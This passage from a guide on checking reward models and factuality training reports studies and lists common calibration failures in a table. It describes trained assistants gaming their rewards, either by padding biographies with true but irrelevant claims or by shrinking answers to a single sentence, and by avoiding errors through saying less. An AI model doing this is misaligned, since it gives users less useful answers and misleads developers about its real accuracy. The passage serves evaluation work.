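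An easy first test for this problem is to have the reward model choose the best answer from larger and larger sets. Many reward models in PPE chose worse programs when they had more candidates. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that their Skywork-Reward-V2 models kept choosing better answers as the number of candidates grew on all five of PPE's correctness tasks, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter version on graduate-level science.

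A reward model that chooses answers well may not train a good assistant. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. The factuality subset had the strongest correlation. They then used 17 reward models for full reinforcement learning. Among the reasonably good ones, a higher benchmark score made little difference to the trained assistant's performance. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the assistant came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top score.

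Amatya and colleagues show how training directly for factuality can go wrong. They reproduced five such methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model, and none clearly beat the model without this training on both short questions and long answers. One method rewarded any claim that a search supported, and 36% of the biographies its model wrote contained true but irrelevant claims. Another reduced biographies to a single sentence, which gave it the highest share of supported claims but an average of only 0.4 supported claims per answer. The researchers ran each method once, with smaller training budgets than the original papers used, so the methods may do better at full scale.

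Automatic checkers can miss or exaggerate such changes. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand and found that the checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A developer who relied on it could penalise an assistant for making true but obscure claims.

Experts therefore need to check new answers after training. The original and trained assistants should answer the same unused prompts, and the experts should judge the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. The experts need access to sources, and more time than Wen and colleagues' evaluators had. McNemar's test applies here too, with prompts in place of pairs. The developer should also record length, refusals and the number of factual claims, because an assistant can avoid errors by saying less.

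Experts should check both the answers with the highest rewards, where exploited weaknesses are most likely to appear, and a random sample. Checking only answers on which the reward model is unsure would miss many errors. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of decisions about which their reward model was least certain, its accuracy on PPE's correctness tasks rose by only 2.8 points on average. Errors that the experts find can become new training pairs, but the next round of testing then needs fresh prompts.

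### Common failures

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gold questions are too easy | Raters pass the gold questions, but the reward model does not improve on held-out confident-error pairs | Add confident-error pairs with expert-checked answers to the gold questions |
| The developer mistakes shared bias for skill | Raters who agree most with one another do worst on confident-error gold pairs, or the new model agrees more with raters but not with gold labels | Measure reliability against gold labels, separately for each type of pair |
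| The same AI model supplies the gold labels and scores the test | Large gains by that model's scoring, much smaller ones by experts or an outside test | Use experts, mechanical checks or an unrelated model for the test labels |
| Calibration treats taste as error | Rankings shift on pairs in which both answers are correct, or raters with unusual tastes lose influence | Ask about correctness and preference separately, and correct only the former |
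| Gains stop at the subjects that the gold labels cover | Accuracy rises in those subjects but not in a subject left out of calibration | Keep whole subjects for testing, and collect gold labels in each subject where the assistant will give advice |
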